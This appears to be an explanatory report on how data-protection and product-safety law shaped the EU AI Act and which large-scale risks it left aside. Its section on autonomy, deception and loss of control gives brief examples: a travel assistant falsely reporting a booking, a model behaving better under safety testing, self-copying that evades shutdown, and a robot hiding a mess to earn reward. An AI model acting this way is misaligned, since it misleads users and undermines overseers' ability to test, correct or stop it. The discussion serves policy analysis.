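# How data-protection thinking shaped the EU AI Act and which risks it left out

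## What are the AI Act, the GDPR and EU product-safety law?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The EU amended it in July 2026. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems or models (or have them developed) and market them under their own name. Others fall on deployers, who use AI systems in their professional work. The drafters drew on two older bodies of EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and product-safety law governs the sale of goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices. They also drew on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose protections include privacy, personal data and non-discrimination.

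The European Commission, the EU body that proposes laws, published its draft of the Act in April 2021. The draft classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk and set requirements for its data, documentation, accuracy and human supervision. It had no rule about people losing control of a powerful AI model. The closest provision required high-risk systems to be designed so that a person could supervise them and, if necessary, stop them, but it concerned one application in one use. The draft did not cover models as such. The opening article of the version that the Council of the European Union (2021) circulated for comment lists rules for selling and using "AI systems", meaning finished applications. In the enacted law, archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the same article also lists rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other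 companies can build into their own products.

It is debatable why the draft took this shape. Officials used to data protection may have looked first for harm to identifiable people, and a model that escapes control need not harm anyone whose data it holds. The draft's timing may explain as much. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission presented AI as a way to improve prediction, optimise operations and personalise services, which was a fair description of most commercial AI in 2021. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, two years after the draft. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what each body of law counts as a risk and who owes a duty to whom.

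### The GDPR

The GDPR protects people by regulating what others do with information about them. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a photograph or a browsing history tied to an account. That person is the data subject. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. When someone applies for a job, the applicant is the data subject and the employer is the controller, even if a software company stores and sorts the applications on its behalf.

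Controllers owe many of their duties directly to data subjects. They must tell people what data they collect and why. People can ask to see their data, have mistakes corrected, demand erasure in some circumstances and object to certain uses. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made without human involvement, so an applicant rejected solely by software may have grounds to complain.

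The GDPR is concerned with risks to these same people. According to *EU AI Act*, Müge Fazlioglu's chart for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, controllers must carry out an impact assessment where their use of data is likely to bring "a high risk to the rights and freedoms of a natural person". The harm can be an unfair loan refusal or a leaked medical record, not only a physical injury. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so an AI system could do great damage by shutting down a factory's cooling plant without the law applying at all.

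### Product-safety law

Most EU product-safety law follows a method called the New Legislative Framework. Legislators set general requirements, for example that a machine must not endanger its operator, and leave the engineering detail to European standards bodies. If a manufacturer follows the officially published standards, its product is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

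Before selling a product, the manufacturer states its intended purpose. It identifies the hazards of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and documents what it did. The product then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The maker of an electric kettle does this check itself, but for many medical devices an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, must take part. The manufacturer then attaches the CE marking, which appears on most household appliances, and may sell the product across the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect goods already on sale and can have dangerous ones withdrawn from shops or recalled from buyers.

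Most of these duties depend on the product being placed on the market, which means a company making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The manufacturer keeps some duties afterwards, such as following up reports of defects, but product-safety law largely doesn't cover a prototype that never leaves the workshop. The manufacturer answers mainly to an authority rather than to the buyer. The owner of a faulty kettle has no right to read the manufacturer's risk file, whereas a data subject can write to a controller under the GDPR and demand an answer.

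Fazlioglu describes the AI Act as a product-safety regulation with some concern for individual rights built in, unlike the GDPR, which grants rights directly. This description fits the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but it fits the bans and the rules on general-purpose models less well because neither depends on a CE marking.

### The parts of the AI Act

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act describes a model as a component that becomes a system once a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and the large language model that generates its answers is a model. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal) and imposes duties for the top three. General-purpose models have their own rules.

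| Part of the Act | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Eight bans apply since February 2025 and a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters | Main duties not yet in application: they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
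| Transparency duties | A chatbot that must inform people that they are talking to a machine | In application since 2 August 2026; systems that generate content and were on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
| General-purpose models | The large language model inside a chatbot | In application since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

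The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Most of them, including the newest, concern something an organisation does to a person using AI. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added the newest prohibition, which covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

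An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be intended for one of the listed sensitive uses, which span eight areas and include CV sorting. It can also be a product regulated under existing law, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A component in a surgical robot is a typical example. Either way, the provider must run a risk management process, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible before the system goes on sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

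Systems at the lowest level carry no duties under this scheme. The Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that they would make up 85 per cent of all AI systems. That estimate predates the mass use of general-purpose chatbots, and because it counts systems, it gives little idea of how much the powerful models underneath them matter. The Act sets basic duties for providers of those models generally, and additional duties concerning large-scale risks for providers of the most capable ones.

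### Three meanings of risk

Lawyers call both the GDPR and the AI Act "risk-based", but the term means something different for each. CV-sorting software can illustrate the term's three meanings.

For a data-protection lawyer, the risk is to the applicant's rights. The software might expose her medical history, or draw conclusions about her from data she gave for another purpose. The lawyer starts from a person and asks what the use of that person's data could do to them.

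A product-safety engineer would start with the software and ask how it could cause harm in use. The Act's general definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, comes from this approach. It combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Providers of high-risk systems must look for risks that arise when customers use the system for its intended purpose, and consider foreseeable misuse. They need to address only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

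Unlike older product law, the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It therefore treats a recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men as defective, much like a kettle with an electrically live casing. The comparison is limited because engineers can test how often a casing fails, while whether a ranking discriminates unlawfully may depend on the job, the pool of applicants and the employer's reasons.

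The third meaning, systemic risk, comes from a model's capabilities. For example, the recruitment software might run on a general-purpose model that can also find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. An assessment of the software's intended purpose could easily miss this ability, because it has nothing to do with sorting CVs. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models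 improve.

Recital 110, a passage in the Act's preamble, lists examples of systemic risks: help with making chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties on their own. This one also lists bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, so the older concern with rights carries over into the newest part of the Act. Under the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in the model's lifecycle. This covers an earlier stage than product-safety law usually does, before anyone has chosen a use for the model or offered it for sale.

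### Autonomy, deception and loss of control

None of the 68 definitions in the 2024 Act covers autonomy, deception or loss of control, although the first two ideas appear in its articles and the third in its preamble. An AI travel assistant can illustrate all three.

Autonomy is an AI system's capacity to pursue goals over many steps without a person directing each one. A navigation app that suggests a route has little autonomy. An assistant has much more if, when asked for a trip to Lisbon under €300, it compares flights, fills in the forms, pays, and rebooks by itself after a cancellation. The Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must weigh the system's autonomy and whether a human can override it. Autonomy can make a use more worrying, but the Commission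 can add the use only if it belongs to one of the listed areas.

Deception is behaviour by an AI system that creates false beliefs in its users, developers or evaluators. For example, a travel assistant deceives a traveller if it fails to book a hotel but reports that the room is confirmed, and the traveller believes it. This definition depends on the effect on people's beliefs and leaves open whether the system has anything like an intention. It also covers a model that behaves better in a safety test than in ordinary use, so that its testers judge it safer than it is. The AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" is narrower, because it applies only where the technique distorts people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

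Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Suppose the traveller cancels the trip, but background processes that the assistant has already started keep buying tickets. The traveller can still stop the purchases by calling the bank. Stopping the system would be much harder if it had copied itself to machines its developer could not reach, because the copies would keep running after the original was switched off. The closest wording in the Act is again in *Recital 110*, which mentions self-replication and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning cases in which a model does not do what people meant it to do.

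## Why did EU AI policy begin with privacy and fundamental rights?

The idea that people might lose control of AI appeared in a European Parliament draft in 2016, five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It became less prominent in each later text, while privacy, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights became the main concerns.

### The Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament cannot propose most EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It made such a request in February 2017, when it passed a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. One of the resolution's recitals mentions the possibility of AI surpassing human intellectual capacity in the long term.

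An earlier draft, preserved on the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack (2016), went much further. It stated that AI could overtake people "within the space of a few decades" and that, if nobody prepared, this could threaten humanity's capacity to control its own creation and perhaps to ensure the survival of the species. An amendment in the legal affairs committee, from around October 2016, kept the warning about survival but placed the danger at "some future point" and called for close monitoring instead of preparation. The recital that members finally passed had no date and no warning about control or survival.

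Some of the concern remained elsewhere in the resolution. Members considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and asked the Commission to encourage research into long-term risks. They also annexed a model licence that would have robot designers build in kill switches.

But the Parliament first wanted legislation on liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes damage. The resolution defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control. The Parliament saw this mainly as a compensation problem. If a delivery robot learns from experience and injures a pedestrian in a way that nobody programmed or could have foreseen, the pedestrian may have nobody to sue. Members suggested compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, perhaps a legal status for the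 most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons". These measures would help victims after an accident without helping anyone regain control of the robot.

Data protection was one of several concerns in the resolution, alongside safety, health, dignity and non-discrimination. Members wanted robots to comply fully with the GDPR, which did not yet apply, and they worried about cameras and sensors in people's homes. They limited their request for legislation to legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years.

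### The expert group's dispute

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outside experts to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write non-binding ethics guidelines. The group published a draft that December and received more than 500 comments on it. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), followed on 8 April.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) started from the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter. The group argued that companies and investors would know what to expect because the EU had applied these rights for decades with broad agreement. It used the rights to identify five ethical principles. Four came from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, be fair), and the fifth was that AI should be explicable. Privacy was one of ten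 practical requirements the group drew from these principles.

The draft also listed critical concerns. Most were about what people might do with AI: identify individuals without their consent, pass a machine off as a human, score citizens, or build weapons that select their own targets. The group feared that whoever controlled a covert AI system could use it to manipulate the public on a huge scale, but it did not discuss a system that misleads its own developers.

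The last entry on the list, "Potential longer-term concerns", was about AI itself. Its examples were conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgements, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system not limited to one domain, that improves itself without supervision. According to a footnote, each generation of such an AGI might build a more powerful successor, and nothing would ensure that later generations kept human values, even if the designers had carefully given them to the first. The group thought all this belonged to the very distant future and might be very improbable, but it recommended investing in research on long-term risks because the harm could be very high. It noted that the passage had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on it.

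In the final guidelines, the passage is a short paragraph near the end. It still contains the argument that high-impact, uncertain developments deserve attention, and it calls for regular assessments. It no longer explains how a self-improving system could lose its designers' values. The examples are now in a footnote, which adds that many members considered them unrealistic.

*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reports that two ethicists in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, forced the change by threatening to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Its claim that the section had "disappeared completely" overstates the cut, and it relies heavily on Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had wanted to keep the section. However, the footnote confirms that the members were divided.

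The dispute over longer-term concerns was largely among ethicists, but industry representatives had been fighting over a list of "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had drawn up the list, which included citizen scoring and the automated identification of people by their faces. According to Klöver and Fanta, the industry members successfully pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". They had enough members to do this, since 26 of the 52 came from companies or their trade associations. The dispute over red lines therefore weakened protection for rights.

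In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines both industry-dominated and short-sighted, and listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the unsolved issues. He repeated the charge in a newspaper article after the guidelines came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces extracts in which he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" but were still the best in the world on the subject. The mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Yet the two sides were closer on the facts than their quarrel suggests. Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but objected to ignoring them for that reason.

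### From the White Paper to the proposal

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document that set out options for a law, opens with a list of risks: opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. The list does not include AI that surpasses people or escapes their control. The Commission wanted to promote the uptake of AI while dealing with the risks of "certain uses" of it, so it was already thinking in terms of applications.

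The White Paper also combines the two legal traditions. The Commission saw an opportunity in Europe's attachment to values and the rule of law, and in its record of building safe and reliable products, from aircraft to medical equipment. Two ethicists from the expert group criticized the White Paper in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, complaining that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

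In its impact assessment for the April 2021 proposal, the Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. The options differed mainly in how many applications the law would regulate and how strictly, and none created a separate category for models with dangerous capabilities.

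The Commission's explanatory memorandum named autonomous behaviour, along with opacity, complexity and dependence on data, as a feature of AI that could harm fundamental rights. The Parliament's demand for control "at all times" was followed by a narrower requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Why rights came first

The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, shortly before the expert group started work. Companies around the world changed their privacy policies, and Brazil passed a similar law that August. EU officials had reason to think that AI rules could have the same influence abroad.

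EU policymakers also had a commercial motive. The White Paper put European investment in AI in 2016 at about €3.2 billion, against €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and described Europe as weak in consumer platforms. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said the thinking was that Europe had already lost the technological race in some areas, but that trustworthy AI could be its selling point if buyers could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds. A reputation for protecting rights suited this plan better than warnings about superintelligence, which might have put customers off AI altogether.

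Most of the harms people could point to were violations of rights. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs. In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service. Two weeks before the White Paper came out, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The court found that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life.

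Each of these cases involved identifiable people and a specific legal right. Nobody could point to a comparable case of an AI system evading its developer's control. GPT-3, the language model that made many people take general-purpose AI seriously, came out a few months after the White Paper.

Expertise is a less straightforward explanation. Every member state had a data-protection authority with staff, case law and experience investigating software, while no EU body tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. That made rights easier to turn into rules. But data-protection specialists did not run the expert group. Klöver and Fanta found that it had no academic expert on data protection, which Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called remarkable. The group's emphasis on rights came from the Charter and ethics as well as the GDPR.

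The EU's legal powers also shaped the proposal, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. No treaty article deals with catastrophic risks from technology in general, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. The Commission based its proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the EU's internal market. The Parliament had suggested the same article in 2017. Article 114 suits rules for products that companies sell across borders, because different national requirements would obstruct that trade. The Commission added Article 16, which covers data protection, for specific rules on personal data, notably the limits on police use of facial recognition.

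This helps explain why the proposal looks like product law with some data-protection rules attached. It explains less well what the proposal left out, because companies also sell powerful AI models across borders, and the EU later relied on the same treaty articles when it added rules for general-purpose models.

### What the data-protection authorities asked for

The authorities that enforce the GDPR were not satisfied with the proposal, which suggests that data-protection thinking did not control it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), published two months after the proposal, they welcomed the risk-based approach but criticised the absence of the person affected by an AI system as a "blind spot". Under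 the proposal, an applicant rejected by recruitment software would have gained no right to challenge the result.

The authorities obtained only some of what they requested:

| Request in June 2021 | Position in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Ban social scoring by companies as well as by public authorities | The ban covers both, where the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment |
| Ban automated recognition of faces and other human features in public spaces, in any context | The ban covers only real-time identification by police, with exceptions such as the search for missing people |
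| Ban systems that use biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation | The ban covers systems that infer race, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other traits, but not gender |
| Ban AI that infers emotions | The ban covers workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Have third parties check every high-risk system before sale | Providers check most systems in the listed uses themselves |
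| Make compliance with data-protection law a condition of CE marking | Providers must declare that a high-risk system complies if it processes personal data |
| Make data-protection authorities the national supervisors | Member states choose their supervisors, but for police, migration and court uses they must pick a data-protection authority or an equally independent body |
| Give affected people rights and remedies | People can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions |

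Data-protection authorities got more of what they wanted on bans than on supervision, where member states and providers kept most of their freedom. The authorities may not have been the reason for the bans, because members of the Parliament and civil-society groups campaigned for many of the same ones.

In the opinion, the EDPB and EDPS also looked beyond individuals and their data. They approved of the proposed law covering AI systems that process no personal data. They objected that parts of the proposal left out risks to groups and to society, and they asked that providers be required to assess and reduce those risks too. Their examples, however, were group discrimination and the effect of surveillance on political expression in public places.

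Their view of human control was similarly limited. They expected AI to severely strain human control and accountability, and they wanted highly qualified people to oversee it, which they connected to the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. The typical failure would be a machine that refuses someone a loan without anyone properly checking the decision. Having a person approve each loan would not solve the different problem of a system that resists correction by its own developer.

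### Did the legislators overlook long-term risks?

Judging by these documents, the legislators very likely thought about advanced AI in the years up to 2019. Members of the Parliament removed a warning about human survival. The expert group argued about self-improving AI for months, and Commission staff helped it prepare its guidelines. The evidence for 2020 and 2021 is thinner. Officials may have considered the subject again and rejected it, or they may have worked from the final guidelines, which covered it in one paragraph.

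The record better supports the view that they knew of these risks and judged them speculative. That judgement was defensible at the time, because AI systems were still built for particular tasks and even Metzinger thought the scenarios improbable. A law with detailed duties for a technology that did not yet exist could easily have regulated the wrong thing.

But the expert group had argued in its draft that a small chance of very great harm justifies research and continued attention; it had not asked for detailed duties. Calling the scenarios unrealistic answers that argument only if the chance is practically zero, and nobody in the published texts tried to show that it was or specified what evidence would justify reconsidering them. The April 2021 proposal would have made the Commission review the list of high-risk uses every year, but it did not require anyone to check whether AI was becoming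 more general or harder to control.

The way the draft grouped its concerns may have made them easier to dismiss. It put the problem of keeping a system to its designers' intended goals under the same heading as conscious machines and self-improving AGI. That problem does not depend on consciousness or superhuman intelligence. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities had described versions of it in ordinary machine learning in 2016, such as a cleaning robot that learns to hide a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none.

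Elsewhere in the same draft, the group had recommended more extensive testing and stricter governance for systems with greater autonomy, without predicting superintelligence. This advice could have led to rules for such systems whatever their use, but the Commission built its 2021 proposal around a list of uses.

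## What did the AI Act take from data-protection law?

Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, law professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argue that EU lawmakers habitually copy the GDPR, which they call "GDPR mimesis". They first described it on 1 April 2021 in *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, on the European Law Blog. The Commission had not yet published its AI proposal, so their evidence on AI came from a law that the European Parliament had suggested in 2020. They applied the idea to the Commission's proposal a year later, in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*.

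In their account, a law imitates the GDPR only if it meets three conditions. It must have a similar set of roles: a decision-maker like the GDPR's controller, people affected like its data subjects, and an activity that the law itself defines, like data processing. It must contain a similar mix of general principles and rules for particular cases. And it must create its own authorities to supervise compliance. One of these features alone would be weak evidence of imitation, because many laws have a list of definitions or a regulator.

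The paper found all three in the AI proposal. The provider was the decision-maker, who affected "users" directly or through importers and distributors. The rules it cited included the exemption for private, non-professional use, the declarations of conformity, the codes of conduct, the register of AI systems and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It gave most weight to accountability, the principle that a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The proposal also provided for national supervisors and a European AI Board, similar to the supervisory bodies in data-protection law.

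The comparison of roles is weak. The 2021 proposal used "user" for what the final Act calls a deployer, such as an employer that screens applicants with AI, and it gave the applicant no defined role.

Much of the other evidence is just as consistent with borrowing from product-safety law. Importers, distributors and authorised representatives are standard roles in the New Legislative Framework, and a declaration of conformity is the document a manufacturer signs before attaching the CE marking. Manufacturers also already had to show an authority, on request, that their products complied. Papakonstantinou and De Hert acknowledge the similarity in a footnote, but reply that product-safety law has no principle of accountability, no duty on authorities to be "impartial and objective", and no body like the AI Board. They are wrong about impartiality, which a 2019 EU regulation already required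 of market surveillance authorities. Their point about the board is stronger, because product-safety authorities had only a coordination network.

The authors do not claim that every EU technology law copies the GDPR. In 2021 they found "not a trace" of it in the proposals for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms, although in 2022 they did see its influence on how the Digital Services Act organises supervision. They argue that the GDPR was absent from those proposals because they built on an older law about online commerce, and that lawmakers turn to the GDPR when their main aim is to protect individuals. They think the AI proposal had that aim, noting that only three of its 85 articles supported innovation. But counting articles is a crude way to judge the proposal's aims, since the Commission also wanted a single set of rules to make AI easier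 to sell across the EU.

### Borrowing and resemblance

EU drafters reuse the same devices in many fields, so similarity alone cannot show where a rule came from. A reference to data-protection law in the rule itself, or wording too distinctive to be a coincidence, is better evidence.

| Feature | GDPR | AI Act | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond the EU | Covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is for use in the EU | Resemblance only |
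| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher, with gentler caps for small companies | Resemblance, but two of the levels proposed in 2021 matched the GDPR exactly |
| Board of national authorities | Can settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions | Advises and coordinates | Resemblance only |
| Impact assessment | Article 35: controllers, where processing is likely to pose a high risk | Article 27: some deployers of high-risk systems | Article 27 refers to Article 35, but the idea also has other sources |
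| Human involvement | Article 22: a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions | Article 14: providers must make human oversight possible | Weak: Article 22 came up in the negotiations |
| Explanation of decisions | Articles 15 and 22: information about automated decisions | Article 86: explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | Strong: Article 86 repeats a distinctive phrase |
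| Treaty basis | Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | The same article, for some rules on police use of AI | Documented in the preamble |

The Act's reach beyond Europe owes at least as much to product-safety law as to data-protection law. Under product-safety law, a toy sold in the EU must meet EU requirements wherever it was made. The Act goes further by also covering AI systems run outside the EU if their output is meant to be used there. Without this rule, a German employer could avoid the Act by sending job applications to a company in India, which would run the software there and send back a ranking. The preamble gives this kind of outsourcing as the reason for the rule, without mentioning the GDPR.

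The European Commission's 2021 proposal set three levels of fines, and the lower two, €20 million or 4% of turnover and €10 million or 2%, were the GDPR's own two levels. This is almost certainly not a coincidence, though turnover-based fines are older than the GDPR too. EU competition law has allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover since 1962. The negotiators later changed all three levels. In the Act as first published, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the lower two are €15 million or 3% and €7.5 million or 1%.

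The AI Board resembles the European Data Protection Board but lacks its power to settle disputes between national authorities. If the Irish and German data-protection authorities disagree about a company that operates in both countries, the European Data Protection Board can make a decision that they must follow. At the AI Board's November 2026 meeting, member states compared experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices, among other topics (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Papakonstantinou and De Hert had warned about this kind of imitation because people who know the GDPR may expect a similar-looking body to have similar powers. For general-purpose models, the legislators instead chose central supervision by the Commission's AI Office, partly because cross-border GDPR cases had moved slowly.

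### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR limits when software alone may make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. A company may use such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

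During negotiations on the AI Act, Belgium (2021) raised the Act's compatibility with the GDPR in comments to the other member states and called Article 22 of the GDPR important. The comments show that data-protection law was part of the discussion, but they don't show that it supplied the text of the AI Act's Article 14 on human oversight. The Commission's expert group had already made human oversight one of its requirements for trustworthy AI, and machinery law had long required emergency stop controls.

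Article 14 also works differently, by requiring the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too readily, override its output and stop it. Even if an employer has a well-trained recruiter overseeing a well-designed system, Article 14 gives the rejected applicant no right to make the recruiter look at her application again.

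Article 86 is much closer to the GDPR. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, if they produce "legal effects" or similarly significantly affect a person. That condition is almost exactly the test in the GDPR's Article 22. A person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final choice, so a recruiter cannot avoid it by approving each of the software's rejections.

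How much Article 86 adds is uncertain, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The EU's Court of Justice has been reading the GDPR broadly, which leaves less for Article 86 to add. In 2023 it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it held that a person refused a mobile phone contract was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

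### The treaty basis for the police rules

The AI Act's clearest borrowing from data-protection law is in its treaty basis. The GDPR rests on Article 16, the treaty's data-protection article, and the Commission also used that article for part of its AI proposal. The preamble to the European Union's 2021 proposal relied on it only for limits on real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The final version (European Union, 2024) relied on it for rules on police use of remote biometric identification in general, risk assessments of individuals, and systems that categorise people by their biometric features. According to the preamble, these rules made it appropriate to consult the European Data Protection Board.

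Article 16 is the legal basis for only a small group of the Act's provisions, which govern what the police may do with personal data. Denmark and Ireland have special arrangements for EU law on policing, so these provisions do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

When the GDPR requires an impact assessment, the controller must complete it before processing personal data. Under Article 35, the controller describes the planned processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people's rights and sets out how it will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

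The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require deployers of AI to carry out an equivalent of the data protection impact assessment. The law firm A&O Shearman traces the fundamental rights impact assessment to the Parliament's version of June 2023. That version required more than the final Act does, including a detailed plan for reducing harm and an account of the risks to marginalised and vulnerable people.

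The GDPR's impact assessment was an obvious model for the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, and the final Article 27 refers to it by name, but it was not the only model. In 2019, the Commission's expert group had recommended assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, discusses the duty's origins in part of *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). His later advice for researchers on EU-funded projects, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), traces a line from the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to the AI Act. Under those 2011 principles, companies should look for harm to any human right, whether or not it involves data.

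Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that sorts job applications with high-risk software does not have to carry out the assessment, although a city council using the same software does. The supermarket may still need to do a data-protection impact assessment.

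A deployer that is covered must describe six things:

- how it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the use is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer, taking account of the information from the provider
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

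After an Article 27 assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment is weaker than the GDPR's in some respects. Deployers do not have to assess whether using the system is necessary and proportionate, so a welfare office could describe the dangers of a fraud-detection system thoroughly without considering whether it needs one. The office also does not have to consult the authority before using the system if the risks remain high. The Act's preamble only suggests involving the people affected, whereas the GDPR requires controllers to seek their views where appropriate.

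The assessment is also broader because it covers rights that have little to do with data. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) lists decisions about public benefits and asylum among the uses of AI that can profoundly affect people's rights. A system could handle an asylum seeker's data lawfully and still contribute to sending her back to a country where she faces torture.

### The draft template of November 2026

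The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the Office had input from FRA and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version once it is published, and an online tool will help them fill it in. The duty to carry out the assessment starts in December 2027, together with the other main duties for listed uses.

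The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), so it covers the six matters listed above. An accompanying notice explains who must carry out an assessment, when to do it and how it relates to the provider's own duties. Article 27 now lets deployers avoid some duplication by referring to the relevant parts of a data-protection impact assessment or copying them in.

Suppose a city council plans to use AI to select housing benefit claims for fraud checks. When it describes its process, the council might notice that it would suspend payments as soon as the software flags a claim, before any official has looked at it. When it describes the groups affected, it might identify people with irregular earnings, whose claims look unusual for innocent reasons. These people could fall into rent arrears or be evicted if their payments were wrongly suspended. When it explains its human oversight, it might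 notice that each official has only a few minutes per case. A careful council could fix these problems before anyone lost money.

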